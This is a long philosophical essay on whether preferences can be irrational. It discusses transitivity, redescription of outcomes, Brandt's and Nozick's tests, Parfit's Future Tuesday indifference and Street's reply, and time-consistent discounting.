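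Some people's preferences do fail the test. A guest might always take more wine over less when choosing between two amounts, but want exactly one glass when choosing among all possible amounts. Her host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, a second. If she takes the first, she will take the second too, so she ends up with none or two, never one. If she foresees this, she will prefer an arrangement that limits her to one glass, even though only her own choices were stopping her from having just one.

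Someone with circular preferences may pass this test. In another example from the same paper, a person accepts one extra volt of pain for $2, and then another volt for another $2, but would rather have no money and no pain than $4 and two volts. Whichever outcome she reaches, she prefers another to it. On this definition, that gives her reason to worry only if she would have turned down her actual outcome when offered all three at once. If she would have been content with any of them, nobody can show her a series of decisions that leads to something she didn't want.

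The smoker may have preferences like these. She might always prefer smoking one more cigarette to stopping, because one more makes no noticeable difference to her health, and yet prefer a life with no cigarettes to a life with a hundred thousand. This may be rational as long as she would accept any of the totals. But many smokers would not accept the largest total in a straight choice, and if they reach it one cigarette at a time, they fail the test just as the guest does. It is also hard to see why someone who would choose $4 and two volts over $2 and one volt should accept the $2 and one volt once a third option appears. *Rational choice* permits this shift, but it gives anyone who finds the shift as puzzling as the circle itself little reason to give up transitivity.

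### The averaging rule

Transitivity concerns only the order in which a person ranks things, but another test involves how much she values them and what she believes.

Suppose a student has applied for one post at a city hospital and another at a country hospital, and can get at most one of them. She thinks her probability of getting the city post is 0.3 and of getting the country post is 0.1. The city post is worth 10 to her and the country post 2, where the numbers measure only how much she wants each. How much should she value getting one or the other?

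The averaging rule from Jeffrey's decision theory, on which Lewis's argument about desire and belief relied, gives the answer. The two posts exclude each other, so:

V(city or country) = (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3.2 / 0.4 = 8

The answer is closer to 10 than to 2 because, if she gets a post at all, it is three times as likely to be the one in the city. If she valued "one or the other" at 6, her attitudes would be inconsistent, though the rule doesn't show where the error is. A value of 6 would be correct if she thought the two posts equally likely. A value of 12 would be wrong whatever the probabilities, because an average of 10 and 2 can't be higher than 10.

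The value of "one or the other" doesn't depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. If she splits the city post into one with night shifts and one without, and those average 10, "one or the other" still comes to 8. Mamou notes that defenders of Jeffrey's theory count this as an advantage, because two correct descriptions of the same problem then give the same answer.

The student might object that hearing she had got "one or the other" would be worse than hearing she had got the country post, because she hates suspense. But then she is giving a low value to the suspense, not to having one of the posts. Her attitudes become consistent again once we describe more exactly what she minds. Broome saw that the same method can make almost anybody's preferences consistent.

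### Maurice and the mountains

Describing an outcome more fully is often harmless. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, which Mamou retells, you are a guest choosing between two pieces of fruit, and your host will have the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and the small apple over the big one. Your preferences seem circular, but nobody would call you irrational. Taking the big apple is rude when it leaves your host the small one, but not when it leaves her an orange. If we count these as different outcomes, your preferences are no longer circular.

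Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that if he turned down the mountains to stay at home, he would look like a coward. If he turned down Rome to stay at home, he wouldn't. So "staying at home" covers two outcomes, and his full ranking, from best to worst, is:

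1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Going to Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

This ranking is not circular. Broome leaves open whether Maurice is rational, but he asks what limits this kind of explanation. Nadia could say that going to the opera when she could have seen the play is a different outcome from going when she could have heard the jazz. Anyone with circular preferences could say something similar, and then transitivity would rule out nothing. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, raises the same worry about attempts to save the requirements of decision theory from counterexamples by describing the outcomes more finely.

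There has to be some limit, and Broome offers two. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home are then a single outcome unless it is rational to care about looking cowardly. Or we could let people draw any distinctions they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice then has two outcomes, but he must not prefer one to the other unless it is rational to care about the difference.

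A Humean can't accept either limit, because both imply that some particular preferences are irrational however well they fit with a person's other preferences. Without a limit, though, a moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of what Broome calls practical preferences, those a person could act on. Maurice's preference between his two ways of staying at home isn't practical, since nobody could offer him that choice. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

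James Dreier tried to save the moderate position by asking Maurice what he cares about. Maurice may prefer mountaineering to staying at home because of how staying would look when he could have gone mountaineering. If so, he should rank staying at home with Rome as the alternative above mountaineering, even though he can't actually face that choice. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational after all.

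Mamou objects with a character, Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She likes cities even more, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She seems as rational as Maurice, but she fails Dreier's test because she has no special feeling about staying at home. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead. Mamou thinks it is too much to make people check every such comparison before they count as rational, but this isn't a strong complaint, because Mauricette only needs to be someone who would answer in a way that fits her choices if asked.

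Mamou's own defence of the Humean is that decision theory always starts from a description of the choice and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. If the list of three options includes everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are inconsistent. If he needs the list of four, they are consistent. Maurice can't claim that both lists are complete, and choosing between them requires a separate theory of how to represent decisions. Mamou admits that Hume's critics might win the argument over that theory instead.

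So Mamou has moved Broome's problem without solving it, but the move suggests a better answer. We could limit redescription by what a person actually cares about, rather than by what it is rational for her to care about. Maurice may say that he minds looking like a coward, but if he would happily stay at home while a crowd of climbers jeered at him, his explanation is false. Nadia's excuse would fail in the same way. A Humean can accept this limit because it doesn't require judging any concern irrational. Broome could reply that it still allows redescription by anyone who sincerely cares about differences that seem not to matter at all. That is true, but it means only that such people are strange, and whether a strange but coherent preference can be irrational is a separate question.

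An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why it matters who sets the limit. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, and the gamble as a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. The numbers are the same in both versions. To call these people inconsistent, we have to assume that "200 are saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome to them. This is safe to assume, because hardly anyone who saw the two versions side by side would say they cared about the wording.

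### Preferences that get in the way of others

The American philosopher Donald Bruckner has proposed that a preference is irrational if holding it and acting on it interferes with satisfying other preferences that are more important to the person. The smoker's preference for a cigarette over a better chance of health is an obvious candidate. It may be transitive and rest on no false belief, but it interferes with her seeing her grandchildren grow up, which matters more to her. Bruckner compares such preferences to character traits. We hold people responsible for being cruel or cowardly although they can't change at will, and he thinks we can hold them responsible for irrational preferences on similar grounds.

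The proposal judges a preference by the consequences of having it, so it faces the objection Persson raised about the demon and the saucer of mud. If a preference gets in your way, you have a reason to want to be rid of it, but that reason may have no bearing on whether its object is worth preferring. Suppose a poet lives under a government that imprisons poets. Her love of poetry obstructs nearly everything else she wants, but it would be odd to call it irrational. Bruckner could answer that he is assessing how well she manages her preferences, and that she manages them badly if she would give up poetry for safety but does nothing to make herself care less about it. That is a fair criticism of her, but it is less clearly a criticism of the preference.

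The test also depends on what makes one preference more important than another. If importance means strength, a violent craving may be more important than the wish for health, and the smoker should get rid of the wish. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, suggests a different measure. His unwilling addict wants a drug, but also wants not to want it and hopes not to act on the craving. A smoker who is ashamed of her craving is in a similar position. We might say that her wish for health is more important because it is the one she wants to act on.

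Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, with no special authority, and that a person might have a third-order desire that opposes it. Sometimes the second-order desire seems to be the wrong one to follow. A boy whose family taught him to despise music may want to play the piano but, because of that upbringing, wish he didn't want to. That wish may do him nothing but harm. The conflict gives him good reason to reconsider both desires, but it doesn't settle which one he should give up.

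### Reasoning one's way into coherence

Inconsistent preferences are common even in simple choices. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a study in which college students compared two jobs, one paying $31,500 with 15 days of holiday and the other paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the job with the higher salary. Later they were asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as good as the first job. Most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with more holiday.

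Psychologists have found many such reversals, and some conclude that people construct their preferences as each question comes up rather than carrying a full set. If so, Kim argues, it is a mistake to require everybody's preferences to cohere across all possible decisions. To meet that requirement, you would have to consider complete descriptions of how the world might be, down to the position of every particle, and no one can grasp them. Kim compares it to asking you to rank alarms by how much they would startle a dog, when all of them are too high-pitched for you to hear. It would be silly to insist that your ranking be transitive.

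Kim therefore starts from coherence within a single decision, relative to the goals at stake in it. This standard alone would be too lenient on the students, since someone could be coherent when choosing a job and when naming a salary, yet still contradict herself about the same two jobs. Kim then builds a wider standard from the local one, by which people are rational to different degrees. That seems sensible, because nobody can make all her preferences consistent, but a student who has noticed the reversal can at least try to decide how much ten days of holiday are worth to her.

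Broome has asked for years whether she can do this by reasoning. He equates rationality with coherence, and he describes reasoning as a process in which some of your attitudes lead you, by a rule, to acquire a new one. For example, you believe that it is raining and intend to stay dry, you see that this means taking an umbrella, and so you come to intend to take one. Broome thinks writers on rationality tend to state its requirements and assume that people can reason their way to meeting them.

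Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, formalized Broome's account to check that assumption. In their model, each attitude has a type, such as belief, intention or preference, and something it is about. A person's state of mind is the set of all her attitudes, and a rule of reasoning takes her from some of them to another. They found that reasoning can lead people to meet some kinds of requirement but not others.

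Reasoning can help people meet requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have this one too". Someone who prefers the opera to the jazz and the jazz to the play, and has no view yet about the opera and the play, can reason her way to preferring the opera. Reasoning doesn't work this way for requirements that forbid a combination of attitudes, or for requirements to have *some* attitude on a question, such as preferring one of two options or being indifferent between them.

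Nadia's case shows what goes wrong with forbidden combinations. If she applies the same rule to her preferences, she will come to prefer the opera to the play. But she already prefers the play to the opera, and nothing in the rule removes that preference. She began with circular preferences and now has two directly opposed ones as well. A sensible person would probably drop one of them at this point, but dropping an attitude isn't reasoning in Broome's sense. Anyone who thinks it should count as reasoning will have to explain which attitude to drop and why.

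Economists who favour "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that are meant to steer people towards better ones, often describe inconsistent choices as errors of reasoning. They assume that careful thought would produce consistent preferences, and that a nudge only steers people to what they would have chosen if they had thought harder. If Dietrich and colleagues are right, careful thought might leave some people as inconsistent as before.

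Broome says in notes on his own papers, in the publication list *John Broome* (2023), that people may be able to reason with preferences, but that such reasoning is hard to tell apart from ordinary reasoning about which of two things is *better*. If Nadia is working out which show is better, she has an easier way out of the circle, because she can't consistently believe that each of the three is better than the next. She would have to look at the evidence again and change one of those beliefs. If she only likes one show more than another, there may be no evidence to look at, and she may have to pick a show and see whether she still wants to swap.

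## Whether an end can be irrational in itself

Suppose a smoker has no false beliefs about tobacco, chooses effective means to her ends and has consistent preferences. She ranks the pleasure of smoking above ten extra years of health. Hume would find nothing irrational in this. Other philosophers think that some basic preferences are irrational even in a person who makes no other mistake, and they have proposed several ways to tell which.

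### Preferences that would not survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt devised a test that relies only on facts and logic, so even a Humean might accept it. In "cognitive psychotherapy", as he called it in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without being told what is worth wanting. A desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. As Velleman (1988) notes, she must consider "all available relevant information". Brandt counted information as available, roughly, if the science of her day or public evidence supports it, and as relevant if thinking about it would affect what she wants.

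Brandt's *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998) uses conditioning to explain how facts could weaken a desire to have something for its own sake. We come to want some things because we have encountered them alongside pleasant ones. A teenager who smokes her first cigarettes with friends on summer evenings may end up wanting cigarettes because of the company. If she often pictures smoking as it usually is, alone and in the rain, the association may weaken and the desire with it. Brandt treats hunger and thirst differently, because they depend on the body's chemistry.

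He lists seven faults that reflection can expose. The examples here are not his.

| Fault behind the preference | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor representation of the facts | A smoker knows the statistics on lung disease but has never pictured being too breathless to climb the stairs |
| A temporary state | A hungry shopper wants three times as much food as he would want after lunch |
| Generalizing from an abnormal case | A dog bit a man when he was four, and he now dislikes all dogs |
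| Overlooking unpleasant facts | A student wants to be a surgeon and never thinks about the night shifts |
| Failing to tell things apart | A singer wants fame but has not distinguished being admired from being followed home |
| Suggestion by teachers | A pupil looks down on manual trades because her teachers did |
| False or unjustified beliefs | A tourist shuns the local food because he wrongly thinks it is dirty |

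*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but who finds sixty too far away to worry about. If facts and logic can extinguish his overwhelming desire to take up smoking, he will refrain, which will serve the desires he has at sixty. The chapter infers that facts can, in such a case, change what someone does without working through another desire. That would contradict Hume, who held that only an impulse can oppose an impulse. A Humean could answer that picturing cancer frightens him now, so a present aversion stops him from smoking.

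A more serious problem is that desires can fade or survive for reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are rational. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that if he vividly pictured other people's insides, he might no longer want to eat in company. The picture would be accurate, but it would not show that anything is wrong with wanting dinner with friends. Conversely, a man may have learned to despise his neighbours so early that no information about them would weaken his contempt, which would therefore pass the test.

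According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt could mean one of two things when he says that the surviving desires are the rational ones. He may mean that surviving makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survives, in which case he has to accept the man's contempt as rational. Or he may mean that desires survive *because* they are rational, so that survival is only a sign of rationality. But then he still has to explain what makes them rational, and he can't do that by pointing to the procedure again.

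The same chapter argues that Brandt confuses a psychological process with reasoning, and that his test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational. This seems right about many of his cases. Someone who loses a dislike of dogs by repeatedly thinking about friendly ones has been through something more like treatment for a phobia than an argument. Whether the smoker's desire survives the test would also depend on her temperament. If she and an equally well-informed friend both pictured a diseased lung every morning for a month, the more squeamish of them might lose her desire to smoke while the other kept it. Brandt would have to call only the squeamish woman's desire irrational, although both women had considered the same facts.

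His test is still useful as a warning, because a person who can keep a preference only by not thinking about its object usually has grounds to distrust it. But the dinner example shows that the warning can be false.

### Nozick's further conditions

The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought consistency was necessary but not sufficient for preferences to be rational. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed 23 conditions, many of which concern how a preference fits with the rest of a person's life and with what she thinks of that preference.

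One proposed condition on rational preferences is that a person prefers, other things being equal, to have whatever she needs to make choices at all, such as being alive and able to learn about her options. Nozick inferred that preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational. Someone who wants to die to escape terrible pain has a reason, so the condition doesn't apply to her. One objection is that a person with no other preferences would have no use for the ability to choose, so it isn't obvious what mistake she would make by not wanting it.

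Another condition is that a preference should be in equilibrium with knowledge of its causes, meaning that it would not disappear if the person learned how she came to have it. A smoker might find out that she prefers her brand because of an advertisement she saw at fifteen, and lose the preference. This condition resembles Brandt's test and has the same weakness. A woman who learns that she loves the sea because her unkind father loved it may stop loving it, but her love was not irrational.

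A further condition covers preferences that people hold for no reason. Nozick held that if you prefer one thing to another, you should have a reason for the preference, have a reason for refusing to change it, or be willing to switch to the opposite preference for a small gain. Suppose a man prefers vanilla to chocolate and can't say why. If he would switch to preferring chocolate for a pound, he meets the condition. If he turned down a million pounds and still could give no reason, he would fail it. This is an attractive way to allow for whims while criticizing people who hold on to them when they could gain a lot by changing.

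But the pound is a bribe, like the demon's threat over the saucer of mud, so Nozick's condition seems to test how sensibly the man manages his preferences, not whether chocolate is worth preferring. Applying the condition also requires knowing what can count as a reason for wanting a thing for its own sake. If liking the taste of vanilla counts, almost everyone with a favourite flavour passes easily, and if it doesn't, many more people pass only if they are willing to switch.

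### Reasons in the object

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that reasons to want something come from what the thing is like. In *Rationality and Reasons*, he contrasts two families of theory. On desire-based theories, you have a reason to do something if it might help fulfil a desire you have now, or if you would be motivated to do it after learning the facts and deliberating. On value-based theories, your reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Parfit admits that desire-based theories are more widely accepted, especially in economics, but he holds a value-based theory on which desires provide no reasons at all.

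Parfit explains the popularity of the desire-based view by pointing out that it usually agrees with his own. Most people want things that are in some way worth having, so both theories tell them to pursue what they want. On a desire-based theory, a student who hopes to be a surgeon has a reason to study anatomy because she wants the career. Parfit would say that her reason is whatever makes the career worth wanting, such as the lives she could save, and that she would have this reason even if she didn't want the career. He allows that a desire can matter indirectly. If giving up surgery would make her miserable because she wants it so much, that misery, rather than the desire itself, is a reason to carry on.

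Parfit thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for *having* desires. On a desire-based theory, the student can have a reason to want a textbook, because she wants to be a surgeon, but she can't have a reason to want what she wants for its own sake. Parfit says facts about the thing she wants can give her one. He calls such reasons object-given, as opposed to state-given reasons like the demon's threat, which come from the effects of having the desire.

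To judge a basic preference in this way, we ask which features of each option count in favour of wanting it, and then whether the person's ranking fits the answer. False beliefs might excuse the smoker, as they excuse the man who thinks the petrol his barman served him is gin, but she has none. She knows that the cigarette would give her a pleasant taste and a few minutes of calm, and that health would give her years of walking, working and seeing her family. If those years are worth far more, she has stronger reason to prefer them, however little she cares about them.

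Parfit gives no procedure for deciding what is worth wanting. He thinks that nobody can explain the concept of a reason in other terms, because saying that a fact "counts in favour of" something just repeats that it is a reason for it. If a smoker says that a life of cigarettes and a bad chest is worth more than a long and careful one, Parfit can only ask her to think again about what each is like. This is a real disadvantage compared with Brandt's account, but the same problem arises for belief. We can't give a rule for what counts as good evidence without at some point relying on judgements about evidence, yet few people conclude that no belief is ever unreasonable.

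### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave an example that seems to support Parfit. He imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though he didn't want to hear anything or fill the silence. Quinn thought this state wouldn't give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. In his view, a desire makes sense of an action only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

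If Quinn is right, the simplest desire-based theory is false. It implies that the man has some reason to turn on every radio in the building, because turning on each one would fulfil a present desire.

A defender of such theories can deny that the man has a desire. People who want something usually enjoy the thought of getting it, notice chances to get it, and feel uneasy or disappointed if they don't. Quinn's man has only a disposition to move his hand, which sounds more like a reflex. Suppose we add that silent radios torment him and that he feels relief when one comes on. His behaviour is now easy to understand, but Parfit can say that the relief is his reason. The defender will answer that relief is a reason only because people want it, which returns to the original disagreement. I think most readers would agree, though, that the example shows a bare disposition isn't enough to give someone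 a reason to act.

Even if nothing counts in favour of turning on radios, it may not be irrational to want to. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) describes Lowry and Peterson's view that some grounds for a desire are neutral, counting neither for nor against it. A desire based on neutral grounds is permissible, much as an action is morally permissible if there is no moral reason for or against it. A man who turns on radios in his own house might have an odd but permissible desire. If he missed his daughter's wedding to turn on the radios in an empty office, he would be giving up something he had strong reason to want, and it would be much easier to criticise him as irrational.

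### Future Tuesdays and Garfield's Mondays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild pain on Wednesday. He doesn't think that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that somebody else will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

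Parfit thought this was about as clear a case of irrationality as there could be. The man's concern depends on a "purely positional" property that "draws an arbitrary line".

Podgorski points out that the example involves two distinctions, one between Tuesday and other days and one between the future and the present or past. Either might be the source of the trouble. Podgorski therefore replaces the man with Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day, whether the Monday is past, present or future. Garfield would have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday to avoid having it with anaesthetic next Monday. When he learns that a painful childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday, he is relieved that it wasn't a Monday. Pain feels the same to him on Mondays as on other days, but he strongly wants not to have it on a Monday.

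Parfit objects partly that nothing about the pain itself explains such a concern, but that can't be enough to make the concern irrational. A mother cares more about her own child's toothache than about a stranger's, although the two pains may feel exactly the same, and few people think her irrational. If Garfield is irrational and she isn't, it must be because the day of the week is arbitrary in a way that being her child is not.

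### The argument from arbitrariness

Podgorski sets out the argument against Garfield in three premises and a conclusion:

1. At any given time, a rational person's preferences are not sensitive to arbitrary differences. (Podgorski calls this Nonarbitrariness.)
2. It is an arbitrary difference between two experiences that they fall on different dates or days.
3. Garfield's preferences are sensitive to that difference.
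4. So Garfield's preferences are irrational.

The third premise only describes Garfield, so the dispute is about the other two, which both depend on what "arbitrary" means. Podgorski follows the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who calls a difference between two things arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

On that definition, the first premise does not normally apply to a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Being chocolate is hardly a reason, but people who prefer chocolate normally like its taste more, and the difference between a taste you like and one you don't is not arbitrary. Someone who likes vanilla more has just as good a reason to choose vanilla. Nobody needs a reason for liking the taste itself, which fits the earlier suggestion that tastes are not open to reasons. The same defence would justify Garfield's preference if Monday's pain felt worse to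 him than Tuesday's, but it feels no worse.

A Humean rejects the first premise. If there are no reasons for basic preferences, then every difference is arbitrary in Sullivan's sense, and a rule against responding to arbitrary differences would forbid caring about anything for its own sake. The Humean could criticize Garfield if his preferences ran in a circle or rested on a false belief, but they don't. Sullivan describes Nonarbitrariness as an elementary requirement of consistency, which would put it among the rules that many Humeans accept. Podgorski seems right that this is a mistake. Circular preferences like Nadia's conflict with each other, but a person who prefers apples to oranges for no reason has only one preference, so there is no conflict. The first premise requires that preferences be justified, which is a matter of substantive rationality.

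Lowry and Peterson, who permit desires on neutral grounds, can also reject the premise, without following Hume all the way.

The second premise is harder to reject, but Garfield might have a reason to prefer pain on Tuesdays if desires can create reasons. Suppose that it is good for people to get what they want, and that everyone has reason to want what is good for them. Garfield wants his pain to fall on Tuesday, so having it then is in one way better for him, which gives him a reason to prefer it. Many philosophers who think that getting what we want is good for us restrict the claim to desires about our own lives, or to those we would keep if fully informed, but Garfield's preference can meet those conditions too.

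This looks circular, because Garfield can't have formed the preference in response to a reason that didn't exist until he had it. But Podgorski imagines Garfield starting with an arbitrary preference, noticing that he would now be better off with pain on Tuesdays, and coming to prefer Tuesdays for that reason. The later preference would be based on a reason even if the earlier one wasn't. Parfit would presumably answer that the only real benefit to Garfield is whatever satisfaction or peace of mind he gets, which could hardly make up for an operation without anaesthetic.

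Another argument is that Garfield is imprudent, and therefore irrational, because he prefers what is worse for himself. But people who give up a holiday to nurse a friend also prefer what is worse for themselves, and they don't seem irrational. If a rational person only has to care about her own good to *some* extent, Garfield can agree and add that he also cares about Mondays. Some philosophers talk of a special "prudential rationality" that considers only self-interest. Podgorski replies that we could just as well invent a "Monday-prudential rationality", which Garfield would satisfy, and that a critic would have to show why only the first has any authority. The critic would probably have to say that caring about Mondays is arbitrary, and then the appeal to prudence adds nothing.

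So the argument from arbitrariness works only for someone who already thinks that our basic desires must be judged by what is valuable, and that what is valuable doesn't depend on those desires. For Parfit, who accepts both claims, the argument is a good one, but it gives a Humean who isn't troubled by Garfield no new reason to be troubled.

### Street's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) argues that we find Parfit's man irrational because we have barely imagined him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post responding to her, describes the two versions of him that she considers.

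In one version, his attitude changes at midnight. All week he is happy to schedule agonizing surgery for Tuesday, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it. So on Monday he has to arrange things so that he can't escape the surgeon the next day. This man certainly has a problem, but the problem may be that one part of his life is mistreating another, almost as one person might mistreat someone else.

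In the other version, he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy, and supposes that some strange evolutionary history has given him a psychological cycle in which he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. Because he doesn't mind the pain, he doesn't suffer in the ordinary sense. When we picture this in detail, it seems quite sensible of him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

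The blog post objects that Indy is no longer the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. His preference therefore reflects a difference in how pain affects him, which is as good a reason as a difference in taste. To test indifference to pain on Tuesdays as such, we need a man whose experiences are the same all week and who treats the day differently only because he thinks of it as "Tuesday". If he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, a Tuesday pain would be as bad for him as any other.

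The post then has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The machine that causes the Tuesday suffering also convinces him it is Wednesday, so his usual detachment doesn't help. If he picks Wednesday, he is sane, but he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, but he no longer looks reasonable.

That is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man, but it doesn't refute Street's wider position, because she can accept that the second choice is bizarre and still ask what mistake it involves. The post's answer is that the choice seems intuitively as irrational as ever. One reader who agreed with the post added that the story leaves out details, which readers fill in for themselves and which careful thought might rule out. For instance, we may think we are imagining someone who knows exactly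 how bad the agony will be and doesn't care, when we are really imagining someone who hasn't taken it in. That person would fail Brandt's test, so we wouldn't need Parfit's view to call him irrational.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides accept that Parfit's man is coherent, and neither would want to be like him, but they disagree about what makes agony worth avoiding. Parfit thinks that what agony is like gives the man a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares. His indifference is then a failure to respond to a reason he knows about, like seeing conclusive evidence for a claim and not believing it. Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values, so a perfectly coherent man who doesn't value a painless Tuesday isn't overlooking a reason to want one. She accepts the same conclusion about other "ideally coherent eccentrics", including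 a Caligula who wants above all to make people suffer. On her view, we can fear and oppose Caligula, but we can't show that he has misunderstood his reasons.

Many people will find that harder to accept than the claims about Tuesdays. Street has argued that the alternative is worse. Many sets of values are coherent, and if one of them were correct independently of what anyone cared about, it would be remarkable luck if it were ours. We would probably be as bad at recognizing the truth as Caligula is. Street compares this to holding one ticket in a very large lottery. But in a lottery we know that every ticket has the same chance, whereas we don't have to think "agony is bad" is only as likely as "agony is bad except on Tuesdays". Street could answer that we find the first more likely only because of the values whose reliability is in question. That is true, but we also have to rely on our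 ordinary ways of forming beliefs when we ask whether they are reliable.

Podgorski lets readers choose between two responses. They can be so sure that Garfield is irrational that they reject every theory on which he isn't, as Parfit did, or they can conclude from the weakness of the case against him that the intuition is less trustworthy than it feels. The first response seems better for the man who chooses agony, because the fact that something will hurt terribly is about as good a reason as anyone could have for wanting to avoid it. It is less compelling for mild preferences that do little harm, because being odd is not much of an objection to them.

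The smoker is harder to judge than either man. She gets something for the health she gives up, and people who know all the facts can disagree about how much a pleasure is worth. But if she accepts the trade only because the illness is decades away, and would refuse it if the illness were due next month, her choice depends on a difference in time. Preferring the near to the distant is far more common than Garfield's dislike of Mondays, but people dispute whether it is any less arbitrary.

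## Discounting the future and keeping to a plan

The smoker who accepts a distant illness but would refuse one due next month gives health less weight the further away it is. Economists describe this with a discount function, D(t), which is the weight a person now puts on fulfilment at delay t. Fulfilment today has a weight of 1. If fulfilment tomorrow has a weight of 0.5, she needs two units of it tomorrow to make up for losing one today.

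The discounted value of an outcome is the value it will have when it arrives, multiplied by the weight for its delay. To value a whole plan, she adds up the discounted values of what it will bring each day:

value of the plan today = u(0) + D(1) × u(1) + D(2) × u(2) + …

Here u(t) is the fulfilment that the plan brings t days from now. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender compares D(t) to an exchange rate between the present and the future. The comparison works only if the same rate suits everything a person cares about, from doughnuts to health, and if what happens on one day doesn't affect the value of what happens on the next. The second condition fails for someone who never wants fish two days running, even if the second fish would taste as good as the first.

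### Three formulas and a change of mind

Most of the debate is about three discount functions. In the table, δ and β are between 0 and 1, and k is positive.

| Discounting | Weight at delay t | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^t | Each extra day removes the same proportion of the weight |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | Each extra day removes a smaller proportion than the day before |
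| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 today, β × δ^t at any later time | Anything not immediate loses a fixed share, and after that each day removes the same proportion |

Suppose Ellen discounts hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + 0.2t) at a delay of t days, and Owen discounts exponentially, with weight 0.9^t. Each values every dollar equally when it arrives. Both must choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31.

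| Payment | Value to Ellen today | Value to Owen today |
|---|---|---|
| $100 today | 100 | 100 |
| $110 tomorrow | 91.7 | 99 |
| $100 in 30 days | 14.3 | 4.24 |
| $110 in 31 days | 15.3 | 4.20 |

Owen takes the earlier sum both times, because an extra day always removes a tenth of the weight and the extra $10 doesn't quite make up for it. Ellen takes the $100 today, but she would rather wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away. If she keeps using the same formula as the month passes, she will prefer the $110 until five days before the first payment, when both sums are worth 50 to her, and the $100 after that.

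A quasi-hyperbolic discounter can also change her mind, but only on the day the smaller, earlier reward is due. If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 per day, she values $100 in 30 days at $59.20 and $110 in 31 days at $64.40, so she prefers the $110. She still prefers it the evening before the $100 is due. On the day, she values the $100 at its full amount and the $110 due tomorrow at only $87.10, so she prefers the $100.

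Ellen changes her mind because of the shape of her discount function, not how steeply it falls. She isn't simply more impatient than Owen, since she gives a payment in 30 days more than three times the weight he does.

### Which discounters keep to their plans

Time consistency means that a plan preferred in advance is still preferred when the time comes, if nothing new has been learned. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the American economist Robert Strotz (1955) imagined a person who plans how to spread his consumption over the years and can reconsider later. Strotz noted that the weight we give to drinking champagne next 26 September might depend on how far off that date is, or on whether it is our birthday. He then assumed that the discount depends only on distance in time, and proved that such a person will confirm his original plan whenever he reconsiders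 it only if he discounts at a constant rate, that is, exponentially.

Ellen's case shows why. On 1 June, 1 July is 30 days away and 2 July is 31, so a sum paid on 2 July is worth D(31)/D(30) times as much to her as the same sum paid on 1 July. That ratio is 0.97. On 1 July, the ratio for the same two dates is D(1)/D(0), or 0.83. She will change her mind about any two sums whose ratio lies between these figures, as hers does at 100/110, or 0.91. To rule out a change of mind for all sums, the two ratios must be equal. The same is true for every other pair of neighbouring days, so each extra day of delay must reduce a sum's value by the same proportion.

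Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person being in conflict with himself over time, as long as he takes the conflict into account when he plans. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model in 1937, also denied that it should guide judgements about welfare.

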